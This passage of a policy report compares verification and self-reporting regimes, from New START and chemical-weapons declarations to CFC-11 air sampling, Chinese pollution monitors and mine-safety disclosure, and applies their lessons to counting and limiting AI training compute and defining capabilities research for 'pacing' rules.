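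The United States declared Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid, then withheld most of the same information that Russia was withholding. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes how the United States skipped its March update and then, from June, stopped sending notifications and telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The United States offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not. The United States continued to warn Russia of missile launches and major exercises under two older agreements, from 1988 and 1989.

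In May 2023, the United States nevertheless published its totals as of 1 March: 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. These were a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia two months earlier. Teasdale (2023), in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*, welcomed the release because it kept the Kremlin from portraying the United States as equally to blame. That may be true, but Russia could no longer send inspectors to check the figures and published none of its own.

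### Whether Russia stayed within the limits

Nobody outside the Russian government knows for certain whether Russia kept its promise. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States reported that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2022, though it thought Russia was probably under it at the end of that year. For 2024, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

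American officials based this assessment on satellites and other intelligence, without inspections, so after the data stopped they could still detect a large violation but could no longer rule out a small one. They also concluded that Russia's conduct did not threaten national security, which suggests that a small excess would have mattered more politically than militarily. The State Department conceded that even full data and inspections would have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

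Much of the doubt arose because Russia's last declaration was one warhead below the limit. If it had declared 1,300 warheads, the same intelligence would probably have been enough to confirm compliance. A regulator whose measurements were accurate only to within a few percent would face the same problem with an AI developer that used 99 percent of its permitted compute.

Independent estimates are too rough to show whether Russia is still below the old limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles in March 2026. The total of 1,596 is above the limit even without counting bombers, yet they judge that Russia appears to remain below it. An error of a few percent could explain the difference. They expect their estimates to become less reliable as long as no new agreement provides data. They also warn that governments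 and independent analysts sometimes repeat each other's figures without readers noticing, so two estimates that agree may come from a single source.

The limits themselves expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe them for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but that the United States had not formally replied by the time the treaty ended. Afterwards, a State Department official rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did.

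Lavrov's condition may be hard to apply. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the expiry that the US Navy had begun to put more missiles on some submarines. In 2023 the United States had declared 131 warheads fewer than the limit, so it could have added some without exceeding it. Russia would have to judge from its own intelligence whether the United States had exceeded the limit. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

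Russia's forces seem to have changed little in the three years without data exchanges, so the exchanges may have restrained them less than their supporters believe, or not at all. But there were other reasons for Russia not to expand. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, was due in 2018 and did not make its second known successful test flight until May 2026. Both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would last, and the United States would have detected a large build-up by satellite.

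Expanding an arsenal also takes time. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. It could arm bombers within days, but submarines would take months and land-based missiles several years. The United States therefore had time to wait and watch when the reports stopped. An AI developer could start a forbidden training run within hours, so other parties would need to react much faster to a missing report.

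### Chemical weapons and Syria's declaration

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states must declare any chemical weapons they own, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit a selection of the factories. Nearly every country has joined, and eight declared stocks totalling more than 70,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

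Members have commercial as well as security reasons to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) describes several members that fell short in minor ways in the early years, often because they had trouble carrying out the rules or read them differently. The other members did not call these lapses non-compliance. A member that suspects another of something worse can demand a challenge inspection of its sites, but none had done so by 2019.

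Syria was a much harder test of the system. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes. President Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by mid-2014.

The OPCW soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete, and set up a team to check it against documents, interviews and samples from the sites. The team found traces of nerve agents in places where the declaration did not account for them. Syria amended its declaration many times and admitted, among other things, to a plant for producing the poison ricin. Ten years after Syria first declared its weapons, the OPCW still did not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

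The inspectors could therefore show that the declaration was wrong, but they could not establish what Syria really had without free access to sites and records, which the government controlled. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised cooperation, and the OPCW said that more than a hundred locations might have been involved in the programme, several times as many as his government had declared.

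Libya's case was similar. It joined in 2004 and declared its weapons, but hid a stock of shells filled with mustard agent, which a new government reported after Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011. In both countries, a new government revealed more than years of inspections had.

Even an incomplete declaration can be useful, because inspectors can compare it with physical evidence. When North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, its first report on its nuclear material in 1992, the agency compared the report with its own measurements and found inconsistencies that suggested the country had undeclared plutonium. Without the report, inspectors would have had much more trouble recognising that something was missing. Inspectors of AI developers could similarly compare the training runs a developer declares with the number of chips it owns, using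 the two ways of calculating FLOP described earlier.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Since 1987, its members have instead been expected to send each other annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Each government decides whether to make its report public. When Revill and colleagues wrote about the convention's support unit, it had only three staff and neither the authority nor the means to detect violations.

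Only a few dozen countries a year sent in a report during the 1990s. The number rose slowly, but only about half of the members were reporting in the early 2020s. A completed report doesn't prove much, and a missing one is poor evidence of a weapons programme, since many of the countries that don't report have no relevant laboratories and few officials to fill in the forms.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and ratified it, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

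When the annual reports began, the Soviet Union submitted them but left out its weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia did not describe it in an annual report until 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged it that year.

Inspections might not have exposed the programme quickly either. Revill and colleagues note that biological and chemical weapons are hard to detect from a distance because the same equipment and materials have peaceful uses. Someone who worked at one of the institutes could explain what it was for, which satellite images could not show. Staff who reported a secret AI training run could be just as valuable.

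### Why states stop reporting arms sales

Governments set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Countries voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft, so that neighbours do not mistake a routine purchase for the start of an arms race. The register sets no limits on these weapons. More than 120 countries reported in some years around 2000, but by the late 2010s only about half as many or fewer did.

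The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, made a similar report a legal duty. Parties must describe their export controls once, and then report by 31 May each year on their trade in eight categories of weapons. The treaty also forbids them to supply arms that they know will be used for genocide or certain war crimes. In Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* (2024), Carina Solmirano, who leads a civil society project that monitors the treaty, says that about 60 of its 113 parties report each year and that compliance has been declining.

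A country that reports can still leave out information for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality, and it can restrict the whole report to the other parties. It may report either the sales it authorised or the weapons delivered. Solmirano's project used to compare exporters' figures with importers', but the two often didn't match because one country had counted licences and the other deliveries. Sometimes the importer had reported nothing. Figures from chip makers and their customers could differ in the same way if one reported orders and the other reported chips installed.

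Solmirano has asked officials why they do not report arms transfers. Some governments have few staff and find it hard to justify the work when their only transfer in a year was an import of 100 rifles. When an official moves to another department, the knowledge of how to fill in the form may be lost. In some South American countries the police, the defence ministry and the customs service each hold part of the information and do not share it.

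Some large exporters with a history of good reporting have stopped, while some poorer countries report early and in detail. Lack of capacity cannot explain why the large exporters stopped. Solmirano blames a lack of political will and points out that the treaty has no penalty for failing to report. The leading AI companies are large and keep close track of their chips, so they would have less excuse for not reporting than a small defence ministry. But without a penalty, they too might stop once reporting became inconvenient.

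Even complete reports would not show whether parties were following the treaty's most important rule. Compliance depends on what an exporter knew about how the buyer would use the weapons, but the form lists only what the exporter sold and to whom. Field investigators have sometimes found diverted weapons in places such as Sudan and then discovered that nobody had reported the original sale.

### Who discovers violations

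Revill and colleagues report that governments and their intelligence services found most of the serious biological and chemical weapons violations that came to light. They say outsiders also detected the significant nuclear cases before the IAEA did, except for North Korea's plutonium. Romania, South Korea and Libya effectively reported their own breaches of nuclear rules. Journalists and the public now help detect violations too. Many observers first learned of the Ghouta attack from YouTube videos, but people then drew conflicting conclusions about who had carried it out.

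An accusation based on secret intelligence may not persuade anyone else. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that violated the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Russia denied it. The United States kept much of its evidence secret, which Revill and colleagues think contributed to the failure to resolve the dispute. It withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Early in 2026, photographs of debris in Ukraine confirmed that Russia had used the missile there, but by then the United States had been out of the treaty for seven years.

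An international body can make such findings more credible if governments consider it competent and impartial. According to Revill and colleagues, no government had openly challenged the IAEA's technical findings as of 2019. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body. When Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack in 1997, the convention's members held a formal consultation, but the result was ambiguous.

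### Comparing the five arrangements

| | Who sees the declarations | Who checks them | How many report | Whether the limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New START** | The other party; the public saw only totals | Inspectors, up to 18 times a year, and each side's own surveillance | Both parties until September 2022; the exchange ended in 2023 | Both met it in 2018; Russia may have slightly exceeded it in 2024 |
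| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | The OPCW and other members | OPCW inspectors | Nearly all members | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Other members, and sometimes the public | Nobody | About half in the early 2020s | The Soviet Union violated it for about two decades |
| **Arms Trade Treaty** | Other parties, and often the public | No official body; civil society groups compare reports | About 60 of 113 in 2024 | The reports cannot show this |
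| **UN Register** | The public | Nobody | About half of the peak, or fewer, by the late 2010s | It sets no limit |

The two arrangements with inspectors have the better records, but inspections do not fully explain the difference, because states choose which treaties to join and prefer those they already mean to keep. Russia was already below the New START warhead limit when the treaty took effect. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, never ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, and Russia never signed it, so much of the trade would go unreported under the treaty even if every member reported.

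States also tend to write strict rules for weapons that are easy to count. Missiles in silos are easier to inspect than bacteria in a laboratory, so New START might have had a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention even if both had used the same checks. To separate the effect of inspections from that of the weapon, researchers would need several treaties that set different rules for similar weapons, and too few exist. Russia's suspension of New START comes closest to an experiment, because the parties and limits stayed the same while data sharing stopped. But it happened during a major war, and the effect is hard to measure without the data.

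Revill and colleagues write that outright violations of these treaties are rare, but the record also leaves out any that nobody has discovered. A researcher counting proven violations of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 would have found none by the Soviet Union, although the Soviet secret programme employed thousands of people at the time. A treaty with good inspectors may also appear to be violated more often simply because they find more of the violations. Syria's false declaration is in the record because the OPCW had the authority to take samples, which nobody had in the Soviet institutes.

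## Evidence from environmental, human rights and company disclosure rules

Arms treaties are few, and their parties keep most of the data secret, so it is hard to tell how much reporting requirements restrain states. Rules on pollution, workplace safety and human rights provide more evidence. They apply to thousands of ships, mines and factories, and air samples or injury counts can show what a party did regardless of what it reported. Researchers can therefore study both whether parties report truthfully and whether having to report makes them behave better.

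### A false zero in the ozone reports

Members of the Montreal Protocol report every year how much of each controlled chemical they produce, import and export. Late and inconsistent reports were common in the early years. An Implementation Committee of ten governments follows up such reports by asking the country for an explanation and working out a timetable with it. The annual meeting of members can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty.

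Developing countries had good reason to report because the Montreal Protocol gave them later deadlines and money to convert their factories, and a country that never supplied its first figures could lose both. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, the members linked aid to better data and to limits on its exports. Russia stopped making CFCs, the main ozone-damaging chemicals, in 2000. Nearly every member of the protocol now reports its data.

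But the committee relies on figures that governments report, and it has no inspectors to check them. According to those figures, world production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) concluded from air samples that someone was still making the gas.

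Their method is a kind of bookkeeping. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, at a rate of about one part in 57.5 each year, so

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

Around 2015, the atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight broke down about 94,000 tonnes a year. The total fell by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so a rough calculation puts emissions at about 71,000 tonnes a year. Using a fuller model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

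Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were expected. But without new production, the share leaking from foam each year would have had to double in 15 years to explain the figures. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the increase. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which suggested a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

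Measurements from stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the search. Nature Asia reports that Sunyoung Park, Matt Rigby and their colleagues used them to find that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the banned gas in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The air samples could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, but campaigners and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

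China had begun inspections and announced tougher enforcement before Park, Rigby and their colleagues published these results. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. The timing makes this plausible, but the inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air samples implied. Eastern China accounts for roughly 60 percent of the decline, with a wide margin of error, and nobody has identified where the rest of the extra gas came from. According to The Conversation (2019), such sources go unidentified because the monitoring network has gaps.

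Atmospheric monitoring thus provided a check that the treaty's reporting system lacked, but it was slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise after 2012, and scientists published their discovery in May 2018. By 2020 the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam, which will leak out for years. An AI agreement would lack this check, because a training run releases nothing that a distant station could sample.

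### What automatic monitors revealed in China

Local officials in China used to measure their own cities' air pollution and report the results to the central government, which considered them when deciding promotions. Before 2013, a city got credit for each "blue sky day", a day with a pollution index below 100. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) describe earlier studies that found suspiciously many days just under 100 and too few just above it. One study found this pattern in about half of 86 cities. It was stronger on clear, still days, when residents were less likely to notice that the air was bad. If an AI duty applied only to training runs above a set number of FLOP, a regulator could similarly treat a cluster of declared runs just below that threshold as a warning sign.

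From 2012 the central government connected the monitoring stations directly to its own computers, which published the readings hourly. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment before and after. Pollution itself should not jump on the day a station goes online, so any sudden jump in the figures probably comes from the reporting.

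When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 percent of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements and monitors at American consulates showed no change at that time. Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually and found clear underreporting in 33. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to underreport more. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent and sulphur dioxide hardly at all. This is consistent with officials responding to incentives, because PM10 determined a city's index on more than nine days in ten.

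The comparison shows that the old reports were false, but it doesn't show that better reports made the air cleaner. VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution* reports that PM2.5, the finest particles, fell by about 40 percent in the five years after 2013, and satellites recorded a similar decline. But the government was running a large campaign against pollution at the time, so it is hard to say how much the monitors contributed. The monitors' readings did reach the public, and online searches for face masks roughly tripled when a city's monitors went online, though publicity about pollution also increased then.

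Automation may not have ended the cheating. Turiel and Kaufmann compared hourly readings from government stations in five cities with those from monitors at American embassies and consulates from January 2015 to June 2017. The government readings were too low more often than chance would explain, especially when the air was worst. This conclusion depends on the American monitors being accurate. If it is right, officials may have moved from altering the data to interfering with the measurement. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of a monitor. An automatic meter in an AI data centre would have the same weakness if the operator could control what it measured.

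### The dispute over American toxic releases

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these figures for each factory in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law sets no limit on releases, so any effect must come from publicity. After the first figures came out in 1989, the share prices of some heavy polluters fell and several companies promised deep cuts. By the end of the 1990s, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list had fallen by nearly half.

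Much of this reported fall, which supporters of disclosure often cite as proof that publicity works, may not reflect a real drop in pollution. The law lets a factory estimate its releases instead of measuring them, so its figure can drop when it adopts a new formula or starts to count some waste as recycled. A company can also switch to a harmful chemical that is not on the list. The political scientists Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton later compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors, and found that the readings did not always show the large cuts that companies had reported.

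Even the real cuts are hard to attribute to the inventory. Congress tightened limits on air pollution in 1990. Large factories also all had to start reporting at about the same time, so researchers had few similar factories that didn't report to compare them with. The inventory surely prompted some companies to look at their waste for the first time, but nobody has established how much of the decline it caused.

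### Tankers that an inspector can check

Comparing the discharge limits for oil tankers with the requirement for separate ballast tanks is more informative, because both rules were meant to reduce the same pollution. Under the discharge limits, a captain could release only a little oil per mile travelled, could do so only far from land, and had to note each release in a record book. Captains who broke the limits were unlikely to record it. Mitchell called the limits "a failed strategy" in a chapter title of his book *Intentional oil pollution at sea*.

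Mitchell (1994) points out in *Regime design matters* that the two rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and that owners could save a lot of money by breaking either one. Compliance with the equipment rule was much higher, and this cannot be because the countries it covered were more law-abiding or because it cost nothing to follow. Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

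Apart from visible tanks and the threat of detention, the two rules differed in how often people could break them and how many had to cooperate. An owner decided about tanks only once, when ordering the ship, whereas a captain could discharge oil on any night at sea. The captain could also act alone, while an owner who wanted to leave the tanks out would have needed the cooperation of a shipyard, an insurer and the private body that certified the ship. High compliance with an equipment rule still does not guarantee clean water, since a crew can dump oily residue from a tanker that has all the required tanks.

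### Mine safety records in company reports

A US law on mine safety is a rare example of a rule that changed who saw information without changing the information itself. Government inspectors visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Their agency has published the results on its website since 2000, but few people looked at them there. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to include their mines' safety violations in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also announce it within four business days.

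In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare about 2,700 mines whose owners were subject to the new disclosure rule with about 23,500 whose owners were not. After the rule took effect, citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by 11 percent more in the first group. Injuries fell by 13 percent more, which is about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

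Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, also fell, as did injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week. Those injuries are hard to hide, and a false report about them can lead to prison. These declines suggest that mines became safer, and not just that inspectors became more lenient once their findings could hurt a company's share price. However, coal mines under the rule produced 7.1 percent less per hour of work, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

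Investors appear to have been part of the reason. A company's shares lost 0.4 percent on average in the two days after it announced an imminent-danger order, and 2 percent after its first such announcement. Before the rule, when the same orders appeared only on the agency's website, share prices did not noticeably change. Mutual funds also sold some of their shares, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. However, the price effects are only weakly statistically significant, and three quarters of the companies never had to make such an announcement. Executives may have paid more attention to safety simply because they now had to sign off on the figures.

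The mines were not assigned to the two groups at random, so companies with public shareholders may have reacted more strongly to the disaster itself. Christensen and colleagues checked for this using a 2006 accident that led to a safety law for all mines, and found that the two groups responded in much the same way. Their result is fairly convincing for mines, but it depended on inspectors who had already established the facts. It may not apply to a rule that put AI developers' own unverified figures into financial reports.

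### Reports on torture

Governments that join the UN Convention Against Torture must report on their own conduct to a committee of experts, first within a year and then every four years. The committee questions officials in person and publishes recommendations. By the end of 2017, however, 25 of the 162 members had never sent a first report, and another 37 had a later one overdue. Somalia's first report was 26 years late. The committee has begun to review some of the countries that have not submitted their reports, without waiting for them to do so.

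Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting and Rights*, found that governments are more likely to report when their neighbours do, and that more democratic governments submit better reports. Autocracies often submit reports that hide their failings.

*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) found a modest improvement in human rights under self-reporting. Creamer and Simmons followed 154 countries from 1988 to 2014, using a score for how well each protects people from torture, killings and disappearances. Because countries that report may differ from those that do not, they estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in a given year and gave more weight to countries whose record of reviews was unexpected. A single review made almost no detectable difference, but each additional review was associated with a score about 0.235 standard deviations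 higher two years later. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution of 2004.

The statistical method corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. If participating countries were better by just 0.1 on the scale for some hidden reason, such as a government's sincere wish to reform, the result would no longer be significant at the usual level. The scores come from second-hand accounts of abuses, since no one can count torture directly.

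Creamer and Simmons also traced how a report might lead to change. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five "shadow reports" from campaigners and other independent bodies for each official report, and these often corrected the government's account. Newspapers in 15 Latin American countries wrote more about the treaty in the year of a review. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the treaty. Members of parliament repeatedly cited this advice, and a law passed in 2016, though without the clause that would have ruled out amnesties. Argentina took eight years to act on a recommendation to set up a prison inspection body. Reports mostly can't lead to change in this way where citizens can't organise or publish freely.

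### Conditions under which disclosure changed conduct

Disclosure seems to improve conduct when it covers something measurable, when someone other than the reporting party checks it, and when people who learn of a problem can act on it.

| | Measurable quantity | Independent check | Audience able to act | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CFC-11** | Yes | Air samples, from outside the treaty | China's government, which could inspect and close factories | Emissions fell after exposure |
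| **Chinese air pollution** | Yes | Automatic monitors from 2012 | Central government | Air improved, for several possible reasons |
| **Toxics Release Inventory** | Yes, but factories could estimate it | Little | Investors and neighbours | Reported releases fell; the real fall is disputed |
| **Oil discharge limits** | Hard to measure at sea | Little | Governments, if they had proof | Widespread violations |
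| **Tanker equipment** | Yes | Port officials and certifiers | Ports could detain ships | Almost perfect compliance |
| **Mine safety** | Yes | Government inspectors | Investors and regulators | Fewer citations and injuries |
| **Torture** | No | Experts and shadow reports | Courts, voters and parliaments in freer countries | Modest improvement after repeated reviews |

A few cases cannot prove such a rule, but some of them come close to isolating one condition. The mines already had records and inspectors, and only the audience grew. In China, automatic monitors replaced reliance on officials' reports and showed how false the earlier figures had been. For tankers, regulators replaced a quantity that nobody could observe with one that anyone in port could see. Torture fits the pattern least well, and the evidence for an effect is also weakest there.

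An audience also has to know whom to hold responsible. A mining company's safety report names its mines, but air samples gave less detail about the source of the extra CFC-11. Researchers traced part of it to a region of China, but did not identify the industry responsible or the source of the rest.

Chip counts could meet these conditions fairly easily. But a company's account of how it divides its computing power between research and serving customers would at first be more like the Toxics Release Inventory, because the company would estimate the figures and outsiders could not test them. If the reported share for research then fell by half, the company might have slowed its research or reclassified some of it as serving customers.

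## Choosing what to limit and how to count it

A company can show that it has kept to a limit only if the limit is defined in a measurable unit, and most calls in 2026 to slow AI development did not specify one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents accuse its supporters of positions they do not hold. An inspector cannot check whether developers will reach a given capability later than they otherwise would have, so a workable rule has to limit something they do while working toward it.

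The main candidates for a limit are the number of FLOP in a training run, the share of compute used for capabilities research (work that makes models more capable), how long developers must wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and capability as measured by tests. A good unit is measurable by outsiders, rises and falls with the danger, and is hard for developers to game, but none of these candidates does well on all three criteria.

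### The operations in a training run

In 30 days (2.592 million seconds), the cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier example, again running at 40 percent of its peak, delivers

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector can count the chips and probably establish the dates. The 40 percent, which engineers call utilisation, is harder to verify. It depends on how fast the chips exchange data, how often machines fail and how well the model suits the hardware, and the developer knows this much better than anyone else. The same month yields 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent and 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. If the cap were 10²⁵, the developer could hide a violation by reporting 38 percent instead of 40.

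A regulator could reduce the temptation by assuming a high figure, say 50 percent, unless the developer proves a lower one. It could also check the result against the rule of thumb based on parameters and text, which does not depend on utilisation.

The rule also has to specify the number format of the operations it counts. An H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double its FLOP without training a model twice as good.

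### Failed runs, synthetic data and borrowed models

A bigger source of error is work that the developer leaves out of the count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computing that a developer does for a model, including discarded versions. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would count only the training of the final model.

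An invented example shows how much can depend on this choice. Generating text takes about 2 × parameters × pieces of text, so a model with a trillion parameters that writes a trillion pieces of synthetic training data uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the rest of the project looks like this:

| Work | FLOP (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|
| Final run, learning from text | 10 |
| A run abandoned after a fault | 3 |
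| Experiments and rejected versions | 4 |
| A larger "teacher" model, whose answers helped to train the final one | 12 |
| Synthetic data | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | 5 |
| **Total** | **36** |

The developer could report 10²⁵ FLOP under a narrow rule and 3.6 × 10²⁵ under a full one. The reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, also depended on what was counted. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of R1, a stronger model used to help train V3.

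If a law uses FLOP to identify dangerous models, the narrow count of the final model's own training is probably the better guide, since an abandoned run does not make the finished model more capable. If the law is meant to slow research, abandoned runs matter a great deal, because developers learn from them. Even the full count needs further rules. For instance, one teacher model may help to train five others, and the law would have to say whether all of the teacher's compute counts toward each of them.

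Casper and colleagues would exempt models and data that a developer downloads free of charge, partly because nobody may know how much compute went into them. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and restarting from it with a count of zero, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within about the previous six months. A company could still build on a rival's open model without counting the compute that went into it. To address this, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included a separate threshold for further work on a model that the bill already covered.

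The proposal also includes a threshold for cost as well as compute. With only a compute threshold, a developer could stay under the limit by using more human-written text, which is expensive but takes no computing. With only a cost threshold, it could use more machine-written text, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many FLOP they took, but it knows what it paid. Developers would justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report open to audit.

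Even with careful accounting, a cap on single runs leaves much research unrestricted, because hundreds of medium-sized runs could each stay below it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that about $5 billion of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went on research and development, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Most of that probably went on experiments and models that OpenAI never released.

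### What counts as capabilities research

A limit on research compute would cover those experiments, but it needs a definition of research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for such a definition. First, cutting the compute used for the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, that should remain true when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

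The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, and it would pass all three. Westover and Sheffield nevertheless exclude narrow safety work, narrow product development and the use of models by outside customers. They want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety, and they think outside access spreads power and lets the public learn what the models can do. If the exclusions for safety and product work prove too hard to judge, they would drop one or both.

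In doubtful cases they prefer to include too much, because wrongly counting harmless work does less damage than wrongly exempting work that speeds up AI. They also pay little attention to activities that use hardly any compute. An idea on a whiteboard, however brilliant, is outside the limit until somebody tests it on many chips.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, take a similar line and count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases:

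- When a company trains on its customers' conversations, or on paraphrases of them, the compute that produced those conversations counts, although it was serving customers at the time.
- A coding agent that the company runs internally counts if it is helping with capabilities research. The same agent repairing the billing system presumably does not, and the two jobs may look alike in the records.
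- Filtering training data counts, since better data makes better models. But Casper and colleagues would exempt a developer that filters out child abuse images, because the only purpose is to protect the public. An auditor would have to know why the developer removed each batch.
- Basic research may help a model that the company has not yet planned. Casper and colleagues regard this as a grey area that no accounting standard will fully remove.

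The harm from over-inclusion falls mostly on safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety but also improves the product, so it would compete with ordinary capabilities work for the same small allowance. A company might then drop it in favour of safety work with less practical value. A generous exemption would probably be worse, because a company that sells models to programmers could describe almost any training in programming as product development.

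The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington suggests a narrower target. It considers "pacing" too vague and wants analysts to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Above that level, companies would get incentives to shift compute to serving customers, developing new applications or working on safety. This would be less demanding for companies, and IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today. But a regulator would have to distinguish dangerous research from other research, which is harder than distinguishing research from serving customers.

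### Why a share of compute is not a ceiling

Suppose everyone accepts a definition. Dean and Larsen give the example of a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities (64 percent for research and 2 percent for customer work that it later trains on). Under pacing, the company cuts this share to 20 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. On the day of the change, compute for capabilities falls by about 70 percent.

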